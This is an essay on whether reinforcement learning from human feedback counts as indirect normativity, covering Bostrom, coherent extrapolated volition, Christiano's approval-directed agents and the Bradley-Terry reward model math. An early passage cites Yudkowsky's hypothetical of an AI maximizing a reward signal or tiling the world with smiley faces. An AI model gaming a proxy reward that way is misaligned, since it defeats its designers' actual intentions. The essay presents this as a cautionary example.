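# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback is a form of indirect normativity

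## What indirect normativity and RLHF are

Indirect normativity is a way of giving an AI system values in which the designers describe how to find out what is good, and the system adopts whatever that procedure yields. Writers on AI safety developed the idea in the 2000s and early 2010s for a hypothetical superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training existing systems. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and training then adjusts the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and developers still use it to shape how language models answer.

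Neither indirect normativity nor RLHF relies on a written list of what is good. This similarity raises the question of whether RLHF is a rough, working form of indirect normativity or only superficially resembles it.

Indirect normativity and RLHF both start from the difficulty that nobody knows how to write down what a powerful AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on the goals of a superintelligent machine, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gave two examples of aims that sound harmless. If an AI's goal is a "reward button" that gets pressed when the AI pleases its users, the AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger numerical records of total reward. If it is trained to make humans smile, it may cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the designers chose a sign that usually accompanies what they care about, and a strong enough optimizer finds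 a way to produce the sign alone.

### Four ways to choose an AI's motives

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described four methods of "motivation selection", which means shaping what an AI wants rather than limiting what it can do. Direct specification means writing out the rules or values explicitly, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. Domesticity means giving the system modest goals that limit it to a narrow range of activities, such as answering questions. Indirect normativity means specifying a process for deriving a standard, and building the system to carry out the process and adopt the resulting standard. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent.

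Bostrom turns to indirect normativity because direct specification looks so unpromising. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If this means the robot should minimize the probability of harm, the other two laws never come into play, since some action will always change that probability by a microscopic amount. A single goal is no easier to specify than a set of laws. "Maximize the balance of pleasure over pain" requires someone to decide how to weigh a pleasure's intensity against its duration, and whether two exact copies of a happy brain state count twice. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any one such question could be catastrophic.

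Bostrom then gives two reasons for taking the indirect route. The first is that we may be wrong about morality, about what is good for us, and even about what we want. No ethical theory commands a majority among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Past societies also accepted serious wrongs. Sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment, and a hundred and fifty years ago law and custom in the American South still supported slavery. Bostrom sees no reason to think the present generation has everything right, and fixing today's convictions in an AI would make today's errors permanent.

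His other reason is that a more capable mind could reason better than we can about which ends to pursue. People would build a superintelligence to find effective means to their ends, so he suggests also letting it do some of the reasoning about the ends. Bostrom generalizes this into a "principle of epistemic deference": a superintelligence's beliefs are "probably, on most topics" more likely than ours to be true, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

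Doubt about our present values is a reason to want a process that could correct them, but that process could be people thinking for longer. The appeal to a better mind is the only one of these reasons for giving the job to a machine, and it works only if the machine reasons better than people about values. Either way, the AI's goal still depends on what people would want. Bostrom's sample goal is for the AI to achieve what we would have wished it to achieve "if we had thought about the matter long and hard".

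With indirect normativity, a mistake is still dangerous, but it would lie in the choice of procedure. The main objection to the method in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, is that a slightly wrong procedure could have devastating results if the machine following it is powerful enough to get its way.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

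Bostrom's main prototype of indirect normativity is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, still counts CEV among the early versions of indirect normativity and gives much the same reason for it: people's current wishes may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent or self-destructive, so an AI should not simply act on them.

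Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. Suppose one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would honor his decision but not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B. CEV applies this idea to everyone at once, and to much harder questions. The AI should act on what would be "our wish" under a series of conditions, which Yudkowsky admits are more poetry than engineering.

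*If we "knew more".* This is the case of the boxes. One fact changes Fred's wish from A to B.

Yudkowsky extends the phrase "thought faster" to cover thinking better as well as thinking for longer. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With an extra week to think, they would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Without it, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

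The condition that we "had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation should include how people change one another, and not produce the person you would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky gives no example of a changed wish here, but one would be a woman who wants her neighbor's tree cut down and, after ten years of talking over the fence, would want it pruned instead.

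The remaining conditions govern when the AI may act on our extrapolated wishes. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", which Bostrom takes to mean that it should act only on what it can predict with fairly high confidence. Where the future depends on choices that humanity has yet to make, it should keep the options open. It should also act only where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. In Bostrom's example, people have different favorite dishes but nearly all want their food not to be toxic, so the AI would prevent food poisoning without otherwise interfering in how people cook. It would disregard my wish that everyone eat my favorite dish.

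Finally, the rules of extrapolation also depend on our wishes. CEV is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Bostrom gives the example of an alcoholic who wants a drink but also wants not to want it, and who may prefer that the desire to drink carry no weight. CEV is also to be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky uses to let the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself.

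Idealization replaces a person's actual judgment with the one they would give under better conditions. Yudkowsky used "distance" as a rough measure of how much idealization an extrapolation involves. The scale starts at your actual decision. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition once it was explained; a medium-distance one would seem obvious only after extended education and argument; and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to you as you are now. He thought distant, wiser selves should be able to stop something we would regret, but that the AI should need much more agreement and predictability before steering the world toward a specific outcome based on their wishes. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

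All of this was only ever a rough outline. Yudkowsky thought that no ordinary computer program could extrapolate volition and that the task needed a generally intelligent AI. Bostrom calls the proposal "the merest schematic" and lists questions it leaves open, beginning with whose volitions to include. He suggests starting with the adults alive when the AI is created, whose extrapolated wishes could then determine whether to include anyone else.

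### RLHF in four steps

RLHF also began with goals that are hard to write down. Nathan Lambert (2026) says in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method emerged mainly as a way to solve "hard-to-specify problems", which come up constantly in systems that people use directly because people often cannot express what they prefer. One of the prompts he uses to illustrate differences of style can serve as an example for the whole process: "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking."

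First, the system writes two candidate answers. A language model that has only learned to continue text from the internet is bad at answering. Lambert shows one such model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then going on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the day of the week on which 2009 began. So before this step, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good replies. It can then write two sensible answers to the panicking speaker. One bluntly tells the speaker that they'll be fine and should practice their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that this sounds stressful, then suggests doing a single practice run, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting.

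Second, a rater reads both answers and marks the better one. The developer or a contractor pays raters to make these comparisons. Suppose she picks the warmer answer. She does not need to give a reason or have a theory of kindness or public speaking.

Third, the developers gather many of these comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers it predicts raters would prefer. It can score any answer, including ones no rater has read, so it may well score warm answers higher when the next user is nervous about a job interview.

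Fourth, the developers train the original system against the reward model. The system answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters can be absent from this stage altogether. (Lambert himself counts three steps: he makes the training on instructions a step of its own, and treats the gathering of comparisons and the fitting of the reward model as one.)

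After training, the system tends to reassure anxious people, though nobody wrote a rule telling it to or showed it the one correct reply. Training on example replies teaches a model to reproduce a particular text, whereas RLHF teaches it which sort of reply is better and which sort to avoid. RLHF suits cases where no correct answer exists. In a later chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert sets two short poems side by side, asks which is better, and contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is. He writes that developers use human judgments to get "an indirect metric for the target reward".

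Lambert uses "indirect" in a weaker sense than Bostrom does. He means that human preferences stand in for a quantity that developers cannot measure, and he warns that the resulting signal is "at best a proxy objective", which training can over-optimize. Developers therefore limit the optimization. The worry is similar to the one in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, but on a much smaller scale.

RLHF is only one of the methods developers now use to finish training a language model. Lambert describes it as the main method for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, used alongside instruction training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that bases rewards on answers that can be checked. When a program can verify the answer to a mathematics problem, developers don't need raters' preferences, and the question of indirect normativity hardly comes up.

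### One author, two ideas

Paul Christiano worked on both RLHF and indirect normativity. He was the lead author of the 2017 paper that made RLHF prominent by applying it to games and robotics tasks. According to *A philosopher's critique of RLHF*, people in that study rated which of two videos was better, and their ratings generated the reward signal. Five years earlier, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano had tried to turn what Bostrom calls indirect normativity into a precisely specified goal. He did not think the result adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was, to his knowledge, the first exact specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without further restrictions would not obviously bring about terrible consequences.

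That history makes the comparison natural but does not settle it, since a researcher can work on two ideas without the later one being an instance of the earlier. There are three possible answers. The first is that RLHF is indirect normativity, because developers specify a procedure and the system takes on whatever standard results. The second is that RLHF is indirect normativity without the idealization, because it uses the judgments raters actually gave, not the ones they would give with more knowledge and time. The third is that RLHF is something else, a technique for fitting a system's behavior to people's approval without trying to find out what is good.

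## What a training method must do to count as indirect normativity

Whether RLHF counts as indirect normativity depends partly on whose definition we use. The definitions agree that designers should avoid writing the values down themselves, but they disagree about how much a training method must do instead.

### The definitions side by side

Bostrom gives the machine the largest role. It must discover for itself what standard follows from the designers' procedure, and keep acting on its best prediction of what that standard requires. He worries that "we may not know what we truly want", so a method that only reproduced our present opinions would do little to address his concern.

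*Indirect normativity*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, defines the approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value "under idealized conditions". A strict reader could treat idealization as optional because it appears as an example, though it is the only example the entry gives.

Idealization is part of the definition itself in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment. The essay's author wants to define the utility U of a possible world w as

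U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, "after an idealized process of reflection"

and would like a powerful AI to choose the action that makes the expected value of U(w) as large as possible. Without the last six words, U(w) would be the author's present opinion of w.

Christiano's definition, which he gave while explaining a proposal for what he calls approval-directed agents, is much looser. It equates indirect normativity with describing what is good indirectly, "by describing how to tell what is good". This requires neither idealization nor a clever machine, and RLHF easily meets it. Without explaining what makes an answer good, developers can describe how to tell which of two answers is better: show both to a rater, or use the reward model for answers that no rater has seen.

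The proposal itself is stricter than this definition. Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This reintroduces idealization, because Arthur aims for the rating Hugh would give after long consideration, not the one he would give in the little time he has. Christiano claims only that approval-direction is closely related to indirect normativity.

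So RLHF is indirect normativity almost trivially on Christiano's loose definition. On any definition that requires an idealized judgment, ordinary RLHF is not.

### Four tests

These definitions bundle several conditions together, and a method can meet some of them without the others.

One condition is that the designers define the standard by a procedure for finding out what it is. Suppose a company wants its assistant to be polite to customers in Japan. It could write a list of rules, such as using surnames and apologizing before correcting anyone. Or it could define "polite" as whatever a panel of experienced hotel managers in Osaka would call polite. The company may then be surprised by what politeness requires, whereas with the list it can be surprised only by the consequences of its rules, as happens with Asimov's first law.

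The judgment that the method aims at should also be idealized. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on whether our values are whatever an improved version of us would value, gives a simple example. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot without consciousness, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the same way. A system that learned from Alfred's present ratings would take good care of Doggo, while a system aiming at his idealized judgment would tell him that Doggo is a robot.

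Ordinary ratings can also differ from the ones raters would give if they knew more. The rater who picked the warmer reply to the panicking speaker had only two short texts and perhaps a minute to compare them. She might have picked the blunt reply if she had known that the speaker's last three talks went badly for lack of practice, but RLHF trains on the choice she made.

Bostrom's version adds that the machine itself should work out what the standard implies in cases people have not judged. He thinks, for example, that nearly everyone wants food not to be toxic. Suppose a new way of storing grain produces an unknown compound that damages the liver after twenty years. No one has an opinion about the compound, but an AI that understands the wish for safe food can conclude that people would not want it in their bread.

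RLHF partly works out what a standard implies, since the reward model scores replies that no rater has read. However, the reward model extends a pattern in the raters' choices, including their mistakes. If the raters liked confident replies whether or not those replies were right, the reward model will tend to give confident replies high scores on new topics too. Working out fully what a standard implies would sometimes mean concluding that the raters were wrong to like a certain reply, given everything else they care about, and none of the four steps of RLHF requires this.

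The remaining condition is that the system must respond when its overseers' judgments change. Suppose that in January raters prefer replies telling new parents to give small babies water in hot weather, and in June they learn that this can be dangerous. A reward model trained in January will keep scoring those replies highly until developers collect new comparisons and retrain it. An approval-directed agent would treat the January ratings as evidence about what its overseer approves of, so the June news would change its estimate immediately. Christiano adds that an approval-directed agent has reason to help its overseer become wiser, whereas an agent with a fixed goal has reason only to become wiser itself.

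Change works a little differently under an idealized standard such as CEV, which already refers to what people would want if they knew about the danger. June's news therefore improves the AI's estimate of the standard without changing the standard itself. In both cases people's improved views reach the system without anyone rebuilding it, so I count both as meeting the condition.

### Who defers to whom

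According to Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, people should defer to the machine's better judgment, including about values. In RLHF, the system instead conforms to people's verdicts, even on matters where it may know more than they do.

For example, suppose a chess program plays far better than Hugh. If Hugh follows the principle of epistemic deference, he accepts the program's moves even when he can't see the point of them. But if the program plays whatever Hugh would rate highest, it will avoid a brilliant sacrifice that looks to him like a blunder. Christiano accepts this drawback for approval-directed agents. He writes that the quality of their decisions is limited by the ability of Arthur, the agent, or Hugh, the overseer, whichever is smaller. His remedy is to strengthen both together.

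Under CEV, the AI defers to humanity's wish as the standard of what is good, and humanity defers to the AI about what that wish is. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) describe a similar division of labor for goals such as "act on whatever values the true moral theory endorses". The designers choose a criterion in place of the moral theory they lack and leave the ethical theorizing to the AI. In RLHF, the raters supply the criterion and also do any theorizing, though a quick preference for the kinder reply may not count as theorizing.

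Training a system to conform to its raters, as RLHF does, is still sensible as long as the raters judge better than the system. It becomes a problem when the system judges better than they do, which is the situation Bostrom wanted indirect normativity for.

### Six methods against the tests

Christiano's 2012 formalization is one of the methods worth comparing. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, describes it as follows. You make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain comes up with. The blogger compares this to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in one line but is hopeless to calculate exactly.

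The AI would only have to reason about what the process would probably output, not run the centuries of thought, as one participant noted in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal. Christiano argued that an AI able to follow our reasoning could conclude early on that torturing people would score badly. Another participant doubted that the AI could deduce this from the formula alone. If the designers replaced the brain data in the formula with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that the AI cannot reverse, the formula would still identify the same brain, and torture would presumably still score badly. But the AI could no longer deduce that from the formula. It would need to know where the formula came from and what its designers were trying to do.

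"Approval after reflection" in the table means Arthur's way of choosing, with an overseer who has had time to think.

| Method | Is the standard picked out by a way of finding out? | Is the judgment idealized? | Does the machine work out new implications? | Does it follow improvements in the judges' views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | No, a formula fixes it | No | No, it only finds ways to score | No, someone must rewrite the formula |
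| Rule list | No, the list fixes it | No | Only in applying the rules | No, someone must amend the list |
| RLHF | Yes, ask raters | No, it uses the choices they made | In part, by predicting choices on new answers | Only after new comparisons and more training |
| Approval after reflection | Yes, ask what the overseer would say | Yes, modestly | In part, up to the limit of the overseer's ability | Yes |
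| Christiano's 2012 formalization | Yes, ask what the modeled brain would conclude | Yes, to an extreme degree | Yes | Yes, but only those the modeled brain reaches by itself |
| CEV | Yes, ask what humanity would wish | Yes | Yes | Yes, the standard already includes them |

For the system being trained, RLHF is much like a hand-written reward, since both give it a number to maximize. They differ in the table by where that number comes from. RLHF is also the only method here that relies on people's judgments and uses them as given.

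The approval row covers several possible designs, and Christiano liked the one nearest to RLHF least. If the builders had a system that understood ordinary language, they could describe Hugh's judgment in words. If the system could only learn from labeled examples, they would have to define his approval through the ratings he enters. Christiano thought learning from examples was promising but would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

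### Polls, spam filters and other easy cases

If describing how to tell what is good is enough to count as indirect normativity, then some very ordinary things qualify. A town council that adopts whatever an opinion poll favors has described how to tell what is good for the town. A spam filter that learns from the messages users have reported follows a standard that nobody wrote down. If these count, learning that RLHF counts too tells us very little.

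Part of this objection is easy to answer, because most classifiers have nothing to do with what is good. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* contrasts recognizing dog breeds, which people can do but can't describe precisely enough for a computer, with acting ethically, which people don't even agree they know how to do. The correct breed label also doesn't depend on the labelers' opinions. If every labeler called a poodle a terrier, a DNA test would show that they were all wrong.

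That answer doesn't cover the poll or a classifier that removes offensive posts, and RLHF is closer to these than to the breed classifier. Dale and Saad call an alignment target procedural if it picks out values as the output of a procedure, such as a referendum. They call a target indirectly normative, in a narrower use of the phrase, if it picks out values through a moral notion, such as whatever a virtuous person would promote or whatever a *fair* procedure would select. A poll is only procedural. If the target is what a fair poll would select, someone has to judge whether this particular poll was fair, and the results alone can't settle that.

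By this sorting, RLHF's target is both procedural and psychological, because it combines preferences that people actually have. Dale and Saad point out that such targets are popular because social scientists already know how to measure preferences and machine learning can extract them, while many moral notions are hard to measure. They also warn that a target isn't right just because it is easy to aim at.

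I think the deeper problem with the poll is that it defines good as whatever most respondents say, so the majority can't be wrong. Bostrom's case for indirect normativity starts from cat-burning and slavery, which whole societies were wrong about, and a method that leaves its judges no room for error doesn't help with such mistakes. Idealization allows for error because, in Carlsmith's account, it distinguishes what a person now values from what is valuable relative to that person. This is a better reason for keeping idealization in the definition than a wish to exclude polls. RLHF developers may well believe that their raters make mistakes, but that belief affects training only if the developers somehow build it into the method.

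### Which idealization?

The idealization requirement has its own problem, because there are many ways to idealize a person and they may give different answers. Carlsmith develops this objection against a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, on which something is valuable relative to you if, and because, you would have certain attitudes toward it after some idealizing procedure. Since those attitudes make the thing valuable, we can't pick the best procedure by checking which one correctly detects a value that was already there.

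Carlsmith contrasts us with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. If we made Clippy smarter and better informed, we could read the slot to confirm that it still wanted paperclips. We wouldn't need to idealize Clippy, since its values are already written there. Humans have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits and principles that the idealizing procedure turns into values. We therefore can't instruct the procedure to "make me wiser but keep my values the same".

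He then imagines that a version of himself with "full information" would be something like a brain the size of a galaxy, which he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something that ordinary Joe lacks the concepts to grasp. The patterns probably aren't conscious. Ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't say whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply gone wrong.

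More familiar cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist and know it would convert you too. Should your idealized self have read it? You now think the novel would corrupt you, but after reading it you would think it had corrected your values. The order of reading may also matter. An idealized you who reads the novel early and the Stoics late might end up with quite different values from one who reads them in the reverse order, even if both eventually read everything.

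Carlsmith considers letting your actual attitudes determine which procedure to use, as CEV does when it refers to the people "we wished we were". But you may be torn about what sort of person you wish you were. And if your present opinion about procedures fixes the procedure, you can't be mistaken in that opinion, which is odd in a theory meant to allow for mistakes. The alternative is to use the procedure that your idealized self would choose. That is circular, and it is easy to find a procedure that would produce a self who approves of it. For example, a brainwasher who turns you into a paperclip maximizer can also make you approve of the brainwashing.

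There is also no obvious place to stop. If someone proposes that your values are whatever ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step, Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers.

He takes three possible replies seriously. Perhaps most reasonable procedures converge. Even if they don't, their results may share a pattern; for example, few people's idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Finally, a vague concept can still be useful, just as some people really are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald.

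I think this does less damage to indirect normativity than to idealizing subjectivism. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes a theory on which "What is right?" means "Where would our present way of deciding lead if we knew more?" from CEV, a proposal about what an advanced AI should aim at. Without a single privileged procedure, the theory leaves no fact about what is right, but CEV needs only a procedure that does better than the alternatives. Carlsmith says that his problem isn't about finding a process you would be happy to defer to over your present self.

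The proposal is still open to objection, because with a powerful enough AI the differences between procedures could have large effects. People disagree about how bad that would be. *Alignment*, a LessWrong post, suggests telling an AI to do what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. One commenter there grants that human values depend on the path they take, but argues that people would love many possible worlds compared with this one, and that picking one of those at random would be a very good outcome. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that if the procedure returns a utility function only slightly different from the best one, pursuing it with great power could produce a completely different outcome. The optimistic view assumes that all reasonable procedures lead to worlds people would love. I don't see that anyone has shown this, and the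 assumption matters more the longer and stranger the idealization gets.

### A few hours at a desk

One critic in the LessWrong discussion of Christiano's 2012 formalization objected that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might be mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that his person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by building a pleasant place to work and a community to work with. But he also saw that someone who found infinitely powerful computers at hand would realize that the situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a smaller puzzle of the same sort, about whether to include hunger in the model of a person. Hunger makes people less charitable, but knowing what it is like is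 also part of why we care about other people's suffering.

When Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, one of the main concerns he listed was that someone who thinks for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they are living in a simulation. He thought this problem was particularly severe for his own 2012 proposal, whose process of reflection he called outlandish.

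His compromise is to ask for much less. Arthur would estimate something like how Hugh would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano suggests adding that Hugh spends those hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. This is close enough to real life that Hugh's thinking is unlikely to wander far, and a few hours of thought are easier to predict than a thousand years.

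Christiano argues that so little reflection can be enough because judging an action takes much less of it than judging a future. To say how good a whole future is, covering billions of years and societies alien to us, you might have to settle every open question about what matters. To judge an action well enough to guide an AI, you only need to know what the AI knows. He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. In Yudkowsky's version, Fred's volition is for the box that holds the diamond, whereas Christiano's overseer only has to work out which box is *more likely* to hold it on the AI's evidence, because that is the best choice the AI could make anyway.

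This works well for boxes but less well for the errors that worried Bostrom. After a few hours of quiet reflection, a sixteenth-century Parisian would probably still see nothing wrong with burning cats. Short reflection catches slips, forgotten facts and bad moods, but errors that a whole society shares tend to survive it. Correcting them may take the long, unpredictable kind of reflection that Christiano had good reason to avoid. He plans to make overseers stronger in small steps, but a few hours of reflection alone won't correct these errors.

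Idealization comes in degrees, and more of it is not always better. Yudkowsky already treated it this way when he wrote of "distance". One commenter on *Alignment* guesses that extrapolation gives fairly consistent results at first, say for someone twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information, but may have no single answer as these resources grow without limit. He advises stopping at a moderate point and treating CEV as a signpost.

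If that is right, there is no particular amount of idealization at which a method becomes indirect normativity. RLHF would be closer to what Bostrom had in mind if its raters had an afternoon, a good library and a colleague to argue with instead of thirty seconds. The difference between treating people's judgments as the standard and treating them as evidence about a better one, however, is not a matter of degree. More time and more books would improve the ratings, but a system that treated the improved ratings as the standard would still have no way to discover that the raters were wrong.

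## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

If ordinary RLHF idealizes its raters at all, it must do so when it turns their choices into scores, because the rest of the training uses only the scores. Most developers do this conversion with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs.

### From choices to scores

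In the Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert sets it out, every item has a hidden strength, which is a positive number. The chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 7 and B has strength 3, a judge picks A 70% of the time. Developers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, which can be positive or negative. This is the reward, and r(A) stands for the reward of answer A. The formula then becomes

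P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is a probability, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 0.85 for A raises it to 70%, a lead of 2.2 to 90%, and a lead of 4.6 to 99%.

The model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no meaningful zero, and a comparison cannot show that both answers are bad. Suppose two replies both tell new parents to give a small baby water in hot weather, and a rater picks the friendlier one. Her choice raises that reply's reward relative to the other's but lowers neither for the dangerous advice. That would require a comparison with a reply that leaves the advice out.

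The formula also places all answers on a single scale. If judges pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they will pick A over C 84% of the time. People may still prefer C to A, perhaps because they notice tone in one pair and length in another. No set of rewards can reproduce such choices, so the fitted rewards are a compromise. Disagreement among raters makes a single scale fit even less well.

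The reward model has to supply r for any prompt and any answer. To build one, developers usually take the language model that they have already trained to follow instructions and add a small layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. They then adjust it to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ ln σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r))

Here θ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, x for a prompt, y_c for the answer the rater chose and y_r for the one she rejected. As in the formula above, σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the σ term is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Σ is the sum over all the comparisons, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 70%, that comparison adds 0.36 to the sum. At 30% it adds 1.20, and at 1% it adds 4.6. Because confident mistakes add so much to the sum, the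 rewards settle where the predicted percentages match the observed ones.

### A confident answer with a hidden error

A hypothetical example shows what a reward model can and cannot learn from comparisons. A user asks which of two loans is cheaper. Answer A names the first loan and supports this with a tidy calculation that leaves out an annual fee. Answer B says the second loan is probably cheaper, though it depends a little on how early the user repays. B is correct. Raters who notice the missing fee prefer B, and the rest prefer A because it is clear and sounds certain.

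With one minute each, 30% of the raters notice the fee, so A wins 70% of the comparisons. The reward difference that fits this best is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

With thirty minutes each, 90% notice it and A wins only 10%:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20

The better-informed raters reverse the order of the answers. If the developers have only the one-minute raters, they can collect more labels to narrow the estimate. With 100 labels, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 labels, it runs from about 0.80 to 0.89, about a tenth as wide. But collecting more of these labels does not move the estimate towards −2.20, the value that reflects what people would choose if they had checked the calculation.

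A real reward model scores answers by features that thousands of them share, rather than keeping a separate entry for each pair, so comparisons on other questions also affect the scores of the loan answers. If raters catch plainer mistakes elsewhere, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to answers with mistakes. Whether it would do the same for mistakes that raters miss depends on how it generalizes, which the formula does not determine.

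Developers can avoid this problem when someone can check the answer. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels marking a whole solution as correct or incorrect, and process reward models, which learn from labels on each step of the reasoning. A checker who marked the step that left out the annual fee as wrong would lower A's score, however tidy the rest was. With such labels, the reward depends on whether a statement is true rather than on which answer someone liked. This helps with loans and arithmetic, but not with how to comfort a panicking speaker.

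### From scores to behavior

Once the reward model is ready, developers train the language model to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the language model in training, which gives every possible answer some probability, and π₀ stands for a frozen copy of it from before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over the prompts x and the answers y that π writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favors answers that π₀ would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalized.

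Suppose A and B are the only possible answers about the loans, and the starting model gives each half the time. We find the best π by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescaling so the two add up to 100%. With β at 1, the trained model gives answer A 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.5 the figure is 84%, and with β at 0.1 it is 99.98%. So a weak penalty turns a 70–30 split among hurried raters into an answer that practically every user gets. With the thirty-minute labels and the same weak penalty, practically every user would get B.

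The penalty is there because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw, and without it training would drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates. It does not correct errors that raters miss in ordinary text. The starting model already gives answer A half the time, so moving to A incurs only a small penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and uses the comparisons to adjust the language model's probabilities directly. It solves the same optimization problem using the same human choices, so it would recommend the same wrong loan.

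### What the formula treats as noise

The Bradley-Terry model does contain a thin idealization. Lambert describes the observed preferences as a noisy reflection of the underlying strengths, so no single choice is decisive. Raters click the wrong button, lose concentration or skim the last paragraph. Suppose a tenth of all choices are random clicks and everyone who is paying attention prefers B. B then wins 95% of the time instead of always, and still gets the higher reward. Random clicks pull every result towards fifty-fifty, so they can shrink a lead but not reverse it, and the right order emerges with enough labels. The fitted reward is therefore closer than individual choices are to what raters would choose when paying attention.

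In their 2017 paper, Christiano and his colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, however far apart the two options are. The plain formula implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap widens, but people still make some careless errors in easy cases.

Yudkowsky's scale of distance measures how much an extrapolation idealizes a person. Removing a rater's slips idealizes her very little, since she has the same knowledge and the same minute to decide, and is only more consistent. Overlooking the missing fee is a different kind of error, because seventy percent of the one-minute raters do it for the same reason, and it shifts all their choices in the same direction. The formula has no term for a mistake that most raters share, so the mistake becomes part of A's reward.

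Economists and computer scientists have criticized this picture of choice on other grounds. Its general form is called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. In a standard counterexample, a traveler is equally happy to go by car or by red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the formula gives each option a probability of one third, although a real traveler would presumably still drive half the time. Another difficulty, closer to the case of the loans, is that the formula ties errors only to the gap in value, while people's errors also depend on how hard the options are to judge. Someone can tell at a glance which of two almost equally good limericks she prefers, yet fail to tell a valid proof from a worthless one, even though the gap in value is much larger.

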